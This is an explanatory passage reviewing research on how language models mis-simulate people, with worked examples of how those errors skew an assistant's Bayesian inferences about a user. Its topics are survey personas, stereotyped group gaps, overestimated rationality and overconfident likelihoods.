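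This explanation fits a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. THESEUS did not make Black voters, young people or college graduates look too evenly divided, although these groups also lean heavily to one side. Their race, age and education came straight from the census, so no statistical model had assigned them incorrectly. A digital twin of a real survey participant normally has that person's own party and past vote, so the problem would not arise.

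The form of the answer may matter as well. When a model has to choose one option, it can turn a slight majority into a unanimous one, which exaggerates the difference between groups with different majorities. THESEUS asked for probabilities instead, which avoids this but can lead the model to hedge. If it gives a loyal Democrat a 75 percent chance of taking the party's side when the true figure is 95, Democrats as a group will look more divided than they are. The prompt also told GPT-5.4 to put 18 to 35 percent on "Don't know" for unfamiliar policy questions. If the model does this for everyone, the gap between groups also narrows. With 30 percent undecided in both groups, support of 80 and 20 percent becomes 56 and 14.

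The Senate test slightly favours this second explanation. Its personas came from a new sampling frame fitted to the 2024 election and to national figures on party identification, but the model again gave probabilities, and the differences between groups were again too small. However, a model that writes probabilities can still give extreme ones, such as 98 percent, and the internal probabilities that Li, Li and Qiu examined in their study of subgroups were already lopsided.

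One version of THESEUS also adjusted everyone's answers towards an estimate of national opinion by adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a group at 30 percent to 54 and a group at 70 percent to 86. Both groups move in the same direction, so this step can't make them converge by pulling one party down and the other up. In a different experiment, the researchers put current news and a national estimate directly into the prompt. The model treated them as instructions for how each person should answer, and the answers converged.

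The choice of questions matters too. Party, ideology and past vote together account for over 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval, so the gap between groups has almost no room to grow and most errors will shrink it. On a question where groups hardly differ, most errors will create or widen a gap. Whether models shrink or widen gaps would then depend on the topic, as it did in the surveys Ratto examined. The models there erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, but widened differences by education, sex and race on other questions. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Running Pew's and Verasight's personas through the same questions, with both forms of answer, would show how much each of these causes contributes.

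A single correction for exaggerated differences would therefore be a mistake, because it would reduce errors where the model stereotypes and increase them where the model already misses a real difference.

### When a label determines the answer

The exaggeration is extreme in some cases. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer 10 questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey, across 63 countries. For each question, they calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, both among real people and in the simulation.

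Politics explains only about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 percent in the simulations. An example with two groups of equal size and a yes/no question that evenly divides the whole population shows how large that difference is. In this case, the share of variation explained by group is the square of the gap between the groups. A share of 1.5 percent means a gap of about 12 points, with 56 percent of one group saying yes and 44 percent of the other. A share of 67 percent means a gap of about 82 points, with 91 percent of one group saying yes and 9 percent of the other.

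The simulations covered only about 100 people per question, and chance can inflate the explained share in samples that small, but by a few percentage points rather than 65. The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were at least as prone to it as the smallest, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues call this over-determination. The model has learned that a trait and an opinion go together, but treats the trait as if it fully determined the opinion. Part of the reason may be that a persona prompt contains only a handful of facts, and a model may treat their inclusion as a sign that they are relevant. A real conservative's answer to a question about banks can also depend on their own bank, their mortgage, a past dispute over fees and their mood that day. None of these is in the prompt, so the model has to rely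 on the word "conservative". Suchecki and Florès found the same imbalance among Europeans with 31 attributes in each persona, so adding traits is not enough to remove it.

Chen and colleagues imagined a company that uses simulated answers to choose which group to target. The models inflated the gaps between groups two to four times, and the company would have targeted the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. In up to 41 percent of cases on the World Values Survey, the models produced a division between groups that doesn't exist among real people.

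The models were also little help in predicting individuals' answers. The researchers compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On the American questions, the best model only tied with the table. On the World Values questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. These results come from prompts made of demographic facts, and richer information can help. Wang cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which simulations based on interviews or survey answers matched people's responses 82 to 86 percent as often as the people matched their own responses two weeks later. Those simulations also had smaller racial and ideological gaps in accuracy than ones built from demographic facts alone.

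### The name of a country

The easiest way to isolate a label's influence is to add it to a persona and change nothing else. Wang did this in September 2026 with the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and 685 participants from each of 30 countries. Wang tested two small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

The basic persona in this experiment gave gender, age and year of birth. For each question, Wang correlated the average simulated answers with the average real answers across countries. The median correlation was −0.03, so the simulated averages did not track how countries differ. Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education, income, politics and household, did not consistently improve it.

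Details about each person's circumstances did not help, though they should have if the model were reasoning from them. The model seems to attach an expectation to the name of the country and give much the same answer for everyone who lives there. In every version of the test, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the individual participants' answers. Asking the model to predict what a person would say worked no better than asking it to answer as that person.

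Naming a country in the prompt can make a model's average answers more accurate even if the model is relying on a stereotype, because some stereotypes are partly true. A 2005 study by Terracciano and colleagues, which Wang also cites, found that people agree about the character of various nations, but that these shared opinions don't match the inhabitants' measured traits. A model trained on what people write would learn the shared opinions along with the facts, so a match with a national average doesn't show which the model used.

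The model's knowledge of countries was not very impressive either. For each country, Wang averaged the real survey results of its neighbours. This average was closer to the country's actual answers than any version of the simulation was, and it ranked the countries about as well.

Some of the errors came from misreading the answer scale rather than from beliefs about people. On 39 of the 42 questions, the prompt gave the scale only as numbers, such as 0 to 10, without saying what the ends meant. On some questions whose scales ran in the opposite direction from the usual one, the model ranked countries backwards. Labeling the two ends in words stopped this. A researcher who saw only the reversed rankings might have mistaken them for the model's beliefs about those countries.

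Larger models may know more about countries than these two did. But the frontier models in Chen and colleagues' study also relied too heavily on labels, so increasing model size alone probably won't fix the problem.

### How outsiders describe a group

A model can also get a group wrong because it learned about the group from outsiders. People usually don't state their race, disability or religion when they write. When a text does mention such an identity, the writer is often someone outside the group. A model prompted to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people write about blindness.

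In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models' simulations of 16 demographic identities with answers from 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. For some groups, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. The simulated members of a group also differed too little from one another.

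An outsider asked to speak as a blind person will probably bring up blindness, because it is all they know about the person, whereas blind people asked about immigration are likely to talk about immigration. The imitation makes the identity relevant to everything, which is another way over-determination arises. A developer outside the group may not notice this, because the simulated answers match what an outsider expects. Members of the group are in a better position to object.

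The comparison is limited evidence about opinion polls, because the participants wrote free answers and the measures are of text similarity. A model could sound like an outsider and still choose the right option on a questionnaire. But for an assistant that reads messages, how people express themselves is at least as important as which option they would choose.

### Details the model makes up

The personas discussed so far were built on facts from real people or from statistics about them. Often a researcher has only a few such facts and asks a language model to write the rest, such as a job, hobbies, values and a life story. The result reads like a fuller picture of a person, but every added detail comes from the model.

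These additions can skew a simulation even if the model answers perfectly for each persona. Suppose half of a population worries a lot about the environment, and 70 percent of those who worry support a fuel tax, compared with 30 percent of the rest. True support is 50 percent. If the model makes 80 percent of its personas worry a lot about the environment, simulated support is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent.

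Ang Li, Haozhe Chen and colleagues simulated American elections and opinion surveys in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025). The more of each persona's description a language model had written, the further left the simulated population moved. The added detail made the personas more vivid but the forecasts less accurate. A likely reason for the shift is that models tend to write agreeable, thoughtful, community-minded characters who are fond of nature, and such people vote for Democrats more often than the average American.

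A skew of this kind would make a simulated electorate too Democratic, whereas Verasight's Senate forecasts were too Republican. The two results are compatible because Verasight took its personas from a frame fitted to past votes and party figures and did not ask the model for life stories. A simulation's lean depends on the whole procedure, including the source of its personas.

When an assistant imagines a user, it is more like a model inventing a persona than one working from census records. It rarely has a profile of the person who typed "just the shortcut", so it has to make up their age, job and temperament. A habit of imagining courteous people would lead it to make the mistake about "please".

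## Models assume people are more rational than they are

To interpret behaviour, a model needs to predict how people act as well as how they answer surveys. The usual assumption is that people mostly do what serves their goals, given what they know. Under this assumption, someone who walks past one café to reach another probably prefers the second.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman explain that if people's choices are close to the best ones for them, a machine can work out what they value from what they choose. But people often choose badly by their own standards. Someone who walks past a café may wrongly believe it is closed, or may not have planned a route at all. People are also inconsistent over time, as when they resolve to skip cake and then buy some because it is in front of them. A system that assumes people choose well would conclude that this customer never cared about the resolution.

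In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that language models often overestimate how rational people are, even though the models' training text is full of regrets and mistakes. They tested five models on both predicting people's choices and interpreting them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

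### Predicting which gamble people take

Suppose Machine A pays $5 for certain, and Machine B pays $12 half the time and nothing otherwise. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so A is worth $5 and B is worth 0.5 × $12 = $6. Someone who always maximizes expected value picks B. Many people would take the certain $5, because people tend to avoid risk when they have a good chance of winning something. They tend to seek risk when the chance of winning is small, as with lottery tickets, or when a loss is likely. If 40 percent of people chose B, a model that assumes everyone maximizes expected value would predict 100 percent, an error of 60 percentage points.

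Liu and colleagues took 9,831 problems of this kind from choices13k, a large collection of human choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. In the main version of the task, the model read a description of the two machines and predicted which one a person would choose. The researchers compared its predictions with people's real choices and with a rule that always picks the machine with the higher expected value.

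Real choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94, but with the real choices at 0.61. With step-by-step reasoning, all five models followed the rule more closely than people did; the lowest correlation was 0.57, for the smaller Llama. Asking a model to choose as if it were a participant gave similar results.

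Part of the gap comes from comparing a yes-or-no rule with human data recorded as shares, such as 70 percent choosing one machine. If those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the correlation would be only 0.87 even if the majority always preferred the higher expected value. The human correlation of 0.48 is far lower than that, so people do depart from the rule. In a fairer comparison, the models predicted the share of people who would choose each machine, and GPT-4o's answers still correlated with the rule at 0.85 when it reasoned.

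The wording of the prompt is a more serious concern. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to instructing the models to assume the rule. It also stated that participants would receive a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, and no bonus if they lost. Under those terms, a machine with equal chances of winning and losing $20 has a lower expected value than a certain $5 (zero) but a higher average bonus ($1 rather than 50 cents). People may therefore have been sensible to depart from the rule in some cases, and the models that followed it so closely mostly did not account for the bonus terms.

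Still, the models' assumptions about people seem to have mattered as well as the wording. When the researchers described the person as a man or woman of a particular age, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the rule at about 0.97 for every description. When they asked it to predict a monkey's choices, the correlation fell to 0.87. The predictions for the monkey also matched real people's choices better than the predictions for humans did (0.63 compared with about 0.54).

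The models didn't assume rationality when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's immediate predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with people's real choices. The best description the researchers found for GPT-4 Turbo was that it weighed the probabilities sensibly in some cases and ignored them in others. A model that ignores probabilities treats a 5 percent chance of $12 much like a 50 percent chance.

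Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's real choices slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but increased the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. One likely reason for the larger error is that the model gave the same answer every time when it reasoned, so its simulated people all made the same choice about each gamble. This is the homogenization found in surveys, except that the shared choice was usually the one with the higher expected value, whether or not most real people chose it.

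### Reading a preference from a choice

The second task came from Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. They gave 85 students cards that each described a choice somebody had made between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks. Knowing nothing else about the person, the students ranked the 47 different choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy or could tolerate a particular shock.

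The researchers compared these rankings with a formal model of a roughly rational chooser. It assigns each item a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and adds up the utilities in each bag. If Uⱼ is the total for bag j, the probability of choosing that bag is:

P(bag j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(Uₖ) over all the bags k

The person usually takes the bag they value most, but not always. Suppose each candy has a utility of either 1 or 2, with a 40 percent prior probability of 2. Somebody chooses a red candy over a blue one. If red is worth 2 to them, they would make this choice 73 percent of the time when blue is worth 1, and 50 percent when blue is also worth 2. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.64. If red is worth 1, the same calculation gives 0.41. By Bayes' rule, the probability that red is worth 2 rises from 40 percent to 0.4 × 0.64 ÷ (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6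 × 0.41), or about 51 percent.

Other choices are stronger or weaker evidence that the person wanted red. If they gave up a blue and a green candy to get a red one, the probability rises to 56 percent. If they took red and blue together instead of a single green candy, it rises only to 45 percent, because they may have wanted the blue one or simply more candy. If both bags contained a red candy, it stays at 40 percent.

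Jern and colleagues found that this model's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candies. For shocks, two versions of the model had correlations of 0.90 and 0.93.

Liu and colleagues gave the same choices to the language models. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank all 47 at once, so the researchers presented every possible pair, 1,081 in all, and asked which choice more strongly suggested a liking for the candy. They ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. The table shows GPT-4o's correlations on both tasks.

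| What GPT-4o's answers are compared with | With step-by-step reasoning | Immediate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles: the higher expected value | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Gambles: people's real choices | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Candies: the rational model | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Candies: human observers | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Shocks: the rational model | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Shocks: human observers | 0.87 | 0.51 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o interpreted choices almost exactly as the students did. The students departed from the rational model more often when the choices involved shocks, and whenever they departed from it, GPT-4o tended to do the same. It may have learned both how people interpret one another and how an ideal reasoner would.

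Liu and colleagues conclude that the models consistently assume people are more rational than they are, both when predicting choices and when inferring preferences from them. The gambles support this better than the candies do, because a ranking can't show how rational the observer thinks people are. The next table gives the probability, in percent, that red is worth 2 under three assumptions about how people choose. The middle column uses the formula above. In the "loose" column, differences in utility count half as much. In the "strict" column, people always take the bag they value most and toss a coin when two are equal.

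| Observed choice | Loose | Formula | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue, not red and green | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Red and blue, not green | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| Red, not blue | 46 | 51 | 64 |
| Red, not blue or green | 48 | 56 | 78 |

The conclusions differ a lot, but the order is the same in every column. An observer who thinks people barely follow their preferences could produce the same ranking as one who thinks they follow them perfectly. A high correlation shows that GPT-4o infers preferences from choices sensibly, but it doesn't show that its conclusions are too strong. In a separate experiment, Jern and colleagues found that human observers don't expect others to be perfect maximizers.

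The study also can't measure how often GPT-4o's inferences were wrong, because nobody recorded how much the choosers liked the red candy.

### When human judges make the same mistake

The evidence that people overestimate one another's rationality comes mainly from other studies. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who asked people to predict how others would choose between risky options. People correctly predicted when others would avoid or seek risk, but underestimated how strong these tendencies were. They predicted choices closer to risk neutrality (caring only about expected value) than their own. Liu and colleagues didn't collect human predictions for their gambles, so nobody knows whether the models overestimated people's rationality more than people would have.

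This matters for anyone who checks a model's interpretations by asking humans. Suppose the user who wanted "just the shortcut" has never turned on the setting for short answers because they have never opened the settings menu. An assistant that assumes users are rational may conclude that this user likes long answers, since someone who disliked them would have changed the setting. A human rater may find this convincing because the rater also expects people to act on their preferences, so neither notices the error.

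A human judge can therefore have the same blind spot as the model, so a system can agree with human interpreters and still be wrong about human behaviour. Several of the inverse planning tests described earlier measured this agreement, or something close to it, by scoring systems against human judgments or an ideal observer. Testing for this particular error requires comparing systems with records of what people did or wanted, rather than with other people's opinions about them.

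Liu and colleagues suggest two ways training might produce this assumption. Editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles, so the text a model learns from may make people look more reasonable than they are. When raters later choose between a model's replies, they may favor replies that match how they expect others to behave, rather than how people actually behave. The study didn't test either explanation.

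They also propose training one model to meet people's expectations and another to behave like people. An assistant that interprets users needs to do both. Its own arithmetic should be better than the user's, but its forward model of the user should include the arithmetic mistakes the user is likely to make.

### Newer tests point both ways

Candies and abstract gambles are very different from everyday conversation, and all five models date from 2024. Later studies with more realistic situations and newer models don't support the claim that models always assume people are more rational than they are.

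*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,648 people made a decision while talking to a chatbot. Some of the six decision problems tested framing, in which a different description of the same options changes what people choose. Others tested status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. In one of these, people imagined being an assistant professor and decided whether to stay at their college or move to another. Each participant had either a simple or a mentally demanding chat beforehand. People showed a clear bias in six of the 12 combinations of problem and chat type.

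The models received each person's demographic details and the conversation so far, then predicted the decision. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether people would show a bias in 9 of the 12 cases, while the newer GPT-5 did so in only 4. In all three of its mistakes, GPT-4.1 predicted a bias that people didn't show, and it often exaggerated the real ones. After the simple chat, the status quo effect in the college problem was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1, on a scale with a maximum of about 3.14. An effect of 0.46 could be a rise from 50 to 72 percent, while 2.78 is roughly a rise from 1 to 99 percent.

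GPT-4.1 simulated people as more biased than they are. The problems are classic ones, and Pilli and Nallur point out that the model may have matched patterns from existing material about them. If so, it would attribute the textbook bias to everyone, much as the models in the survey studies attributed a party's typical opinion to every member. Telling GPT-4.1 to act like a person highly susceptible to biases made its simulations worse. It then showed a bias in 11 of the 12 cases and was right about only 7.

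The models' predictions also depended little on the individual. When the researchers replaced participants' replies in the earlier chat with random text, the accuracy of GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed. Including the conversation in the prompt improved predictions on some problems, but apparently because of its structure rather than anything the person had said.

Other researchers have examined the models' own choices. This is weaker evidence about how models see people, but it is relevant if a model predicts others by working out what it would do itself. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models 16 classic psychology questions. Six concerned preferences. For example, in one scenario you receive $1,000, then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In another, you receive $2,000, then choose between a certain loss of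 $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices offer the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions concerned beliefs, such as whether a coin is due to land on heads after a run of tails.

More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six preference questions and the correct answer to all ten belief questions. If this carries over to simulated people, they would dislike losses as real people do but draw better conclusions from evidence. An assistant that relied on these simulations to interpret a user might mistake the user's misunderstanding for an unusual preference.

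The advanced models in that comparison, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, so the trend may not have continued. Bini and colleagues also found that telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational, which is another reason to suspect that the mention of maximizing dollars influenced the results on gambles.

Even when a model makes the same choice as a person, it may not weigh the same things. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 recent models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. A cue before each question presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical errand. According to the theory they tested, people care more about quality and less about price when a purchase is a treat. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat,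 as people do. But the models gave more weight to quality and less to price, as the theory predicts, in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned step by step were reliably less sensitive to the cues.

When an assistant interprets a person's choice, the weight the person gave each factor matters more than the choice itself. If a shopper buys expensive jam as a treat, the assistant has to judge how much the occasion contributed before it concludes that the shopper always wants the best. Sun and colleagues based their expectations about people on theory and earlier experiments and didn't put the same questions to human shoppers, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

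One 2026 study, *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih), tested how models interpret behaviour and found an error that a rational observer wouldn't make. The researchers told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had the same value. In one condition, the models then read that people had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would take the larger amount, so these choices don't show which currency people like. GPT-4o still concluded in every reply that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices.

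The prompt encouraged this reading by saying that people "tend to treat them differently" and using the word "prefer". Yechiam and Tarabeih also didn't test whether human readers would make the same mistake. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the candy task, where GPT-4o had to compare two choices and reason about them, and its rankings mostly agreed with those of people who understood that a bag's size is weak evidence about any one candy. In this task, GPT-4o received the choices as a description of what people prefer, and its answer overlooked the possibility that the amounts alone could explain them.

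## How an error about people becomes an error about one user

The studies so far measured errors about people in general. When an assistant interprets one user's message by simulation, it feeds such errors into Bayes' rule, so we can calculate the size of the resulting mistake.

### A terse message counts for too much

Suppose half of an assistant's users want short answers and half want long ones. Users who want short answers write tersely 60 percent of the time, and the others do so 40 percent of the time. A simulator gets this tendency right but exaggerates it, putting the rates at 90 and 10 percent. Simulated users who want the same thing then nearly all write alike, which is an example of flattened variance.

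The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the message = odds before × P(message | wants short) ÷ P(message | wants long)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. For a terse message, the true ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, but the simulator's figures give 90 ÷ 10 = 9. The odds start at 1, so after one terse message the probability that the user wants short answers should be 60 percent, but the model's estimate is 90 percent.

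The ratios multiply if, once you know what a user wants, one message tells you nothing more about the next. After three terse messages, the correct odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is a probability of 77 percent. The model's odds are 9³, or 729, which is a probability of 99.9 percent. With the real rates, it would take about 16 terse messages in a row to justify that much confidence.

In this example, both sets of rates favour short answers whenever most of a user's messages are terse, so the exaggeration doesn't change which type of user the assistant picks. It matters when the assistant has to decide whether to guess or ask the user. If the assistant asks whenever it is less than 95 percent sure, it should still ask after three terse messages, but with the simulator's rates it stops asking after two. Those rates also make its estimate unstable. One terse message raises the probability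 that the user wants short answers to 90 percent, and two long messages then lower it to 10 percent.

Real models show this kind of overconfidence. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) had language models predict real users' likes in Luxembourgish data. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 54 percent of the time and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 72 percent. A simple rule based on each user's past behaviour was right 59 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite reached 69 percent, but the study gives no confidence figures for it.

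*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured an exaggeration more like the one in the invented example. The researchers shifted the simulators' internal activations to make them write more like users and less like assistants. The simulators' messages became shorter and more informal, but the simulators also overdid the interaction style they had been told to adopt, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users.

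The extreme case is a likelihood of zero. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. GPT-4o put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero in 99.3 percent of trials and Claude did so in all of them, compared with 34.7 percent of human participants. An estimate of zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so whoever performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior was.

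For nurses and surgery, zero may be closer to the truth than the human average of 16 percent. But if a model also rounds the chance that a contented user writes "just the shortcut" down to zero, it will conclude from one such message that the user is certainly annoyed, and no later message can change that conclusion.

The order of the questions also affected the models' conclusions. When Claude estimated the shares first, it gave a final probability of 100 percent in all 210 trials. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95 percent. This is some direct evidence that a model's expectations about people affect its conclusion about one person, at least when it has just stated them. GPT-4o mostly stayed below 100 percent, even though its own estimates implied certainty, so a model's direct answer can be less extreme than its likelihoods imply. In the inverse-planning system of Gelpí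 and colleagues, a program calculates the conclusion from the likelihoods, so extreme likelihoods keep their full effect.

### Adding a wrong prior

The model may also start a conversation with a wrong assumption about what the user's group wants. Suppose only 40 percent of users in some group want short answers, but the model assumes 80 percent do. The table shows the probability, in percent, that a member of this group who has sent one terse message wants short answers.

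| Prior | With the real rates (60 and 40) | With the simulator's rates (90 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (40 percent) | 50 | 86 |
| Wrong (80 percent) | 86 | 97 |

Each error multiplies the odds by six, so the two together multiply them by 36. They turn an even chance into about 97%, while either error alone would have raised it to about 86%.

Collecting more messages helps correct a wrong prior, but if the likelihoods are wrong, it can make the assistant more overconfident. After three terse messages, the wrong prior still multiplies the odds by six, but the wrong likelihoods multiply them by 6³ = 216. If the likelihoods are right, a user can overcome the wrong prior by sending five more long messages than terse ones.

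### Errors that cancel

Some errors about people do no harm. Suppose another simulator thinks everyone writes tersely half as often as they do, with rates of 30 and 20 percent instead of 60 and 40. The likelihood ratio is still 1.5, so a terse message still leads to 60 percent. Any factor that multiplies both likelihoods drops out of the division. (Survey contrasts can cancel a shared error too, but by subtraction.)

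*Language and Experience* (2025) models how people learn a task from experience and advice. It uses the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to estimate how likely a speaker would be to write an exact piece of advice if they held a particular theory of how the task works. The paper states that this is not an accurate model of human speakers, but that the result depends only on how likely the advice is under each theory relative to the others.

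This could make some obvious faults harmless. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers are too wordy and uniformly polite, and that only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns in the customer's role were short. A model that makes every type of customer wordier by the same factor can still interpret a short message correctly. But if it leaves out short messages mainly when it simulates contented customers, it will mistake brevity for annoyance, as in the earlier example of the user who didn't say "please".

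Even an equal factor doesn't cancel for every message, because the probabilities of all possible messages must add up to one. The simulator that gives terse messages rates of 30 and 20 percent gives long messages 70 and 80 percent, when the real figures are 40 and 60. After a long message, it puts the probability that the user wants short answers at 47 percent instead of 40. Its inferences from terse messages are still correct, but it treats long messages as weaker evidence than they are.

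### Why the simulator passes its own checks

The model can check its conclusion by feeding it back into the simulator. After reading a terse message and inferring that the user wants short answers, it predicts how likely such a user is to send a terse message. Its simulator gives a probability of 90 percent. A simulator with the correct rates would give 60 percent, so the wrong simulator looks better on this check.

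*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) used two tests of this kind. The stricter one calculated what GPT-4o should infer about a character's beliefs and desires from its own predictions of how people act, then compared this with what it did infer. The more lenient one fed an inferred belief or desire back into the model and checked whether it predicted the original action. According to the paper, many combinations of beliefs and desires can pass the lenient test. Passing both tests would show only that a model's predictions and inferences are consistent with each other, because neither test compares the predictions with real people.

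A developer could instead compare the share of terse messages in simulated and real traffic, but this check would favor the wrong simulator. Half of real messages are terse, the average of 60 and 40 percent. The simulator with rates of 90 and 10 percent also predicts half, so it passes. The simulator that halves both real rates predicts only 25 percent and fails, even though it leads to the correct inference from a terse message.

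Longer records can reveal the exaggeration. About 28 percent of users should send three messages that are all terse or all long (0.6³ + 0.4³), but the simulator predicts 73 percent (0.9³ + 0.1³). Among 20 users, that is about 6 compared with 15, so even a sample this small would usually show the difference.

This test assumes that the messages are independent. If users have fixed habits, such as always writing tersely because they are on a phone, three messages from the same user will always match. The observed rate would then be 100 percent, which is closer to the simulator's 73 than to 28, so the test would support the exaggerated rates. But the second and third messages would add no information, and the correct probability would still be 60 percent. To settle the matter, the developer has to find out what some of these users wanted, for instance by asking them.

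In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the facts supported each claim in the replies. It agreed with a human annotator on 95 percent of a sample of 400 claims. Depending on the model, it judged 35 to 49 percent of the claims to be unsupported. These were stereotypes or inventions, although some could still have been true.

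The models then audited their own replies. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B flagged 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49 percent. Models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to have more unsupported ones (a rank correlation of −0.60), but with only 12 models, the true correlation could be close to zero. The audits were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. For nine of the 12 models, they distinguished a reply with many unsupported claims from one with few at least three times out of four. This makes sense because a model can compare a claim with three facts it has just read. Checking the rates of 90 and 10 percent would require facts about users that aren't in the conversation.

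Longer records also help only if the assistant revises its conclusions. In a small pilot, Sun, Zhang and Sheng had the models maintain a memory of two invented users over eight rounds. No model removed an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described their first leisure trip to a big city. However, the models had instructions to preserve what they had stored, which probably explains part of this.

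### How wrong can the inferred preferences be?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what someone values from what they do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about how much a wrong model of people distorts this inference.

In their setting, a set of numbers θ, called reward parameters, represents the person's values, such as how much they like brevity. The program uses an assumed model of how people with each θ behave, and picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. The researchers measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour, which is the average of log(real probability ÷ assumed probability) over the person's real actions. It is zero when the two probabilities match. For users who want short answers in the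 terse-message example, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.31.

The discouraging theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, some possible human behaviour stays within the limit but makes the inferred θ badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ. This holds even when the observed actions are the ones the person was most likely to take. In the proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that real behaviour would differ from the model in just those places.

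Text isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model that reads messages. But there are so many possible messages that something similar can happen. For example, a phrase might appear in one message in 10,000, whatever kind of answer the user wants. If the model estimates its rate as one in a million among users who want short answers, the divergence is less than 0.0004, but when somebody writes the phrase, the model's probability that they want short answers falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. A simulator can therefore score very well on average over all messages and still misread people who use unusual wording.

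The encouraging theorem limits the expected error:

E[squared error in θ] ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D is the divergence at the person's true θ, averaged over the situations they encounter. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, so any improvement in the model of people lowers it.

The theorem assumes that a single θ fits the person's behaviour best and that the probability of an action is strongly log-concave in θ. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of the probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. The plot then has a single peak, and the fit gets rapidly worse away from it. A small divergence means that the true θ fits almost as well as possible, so the true θ must be close to the peak.

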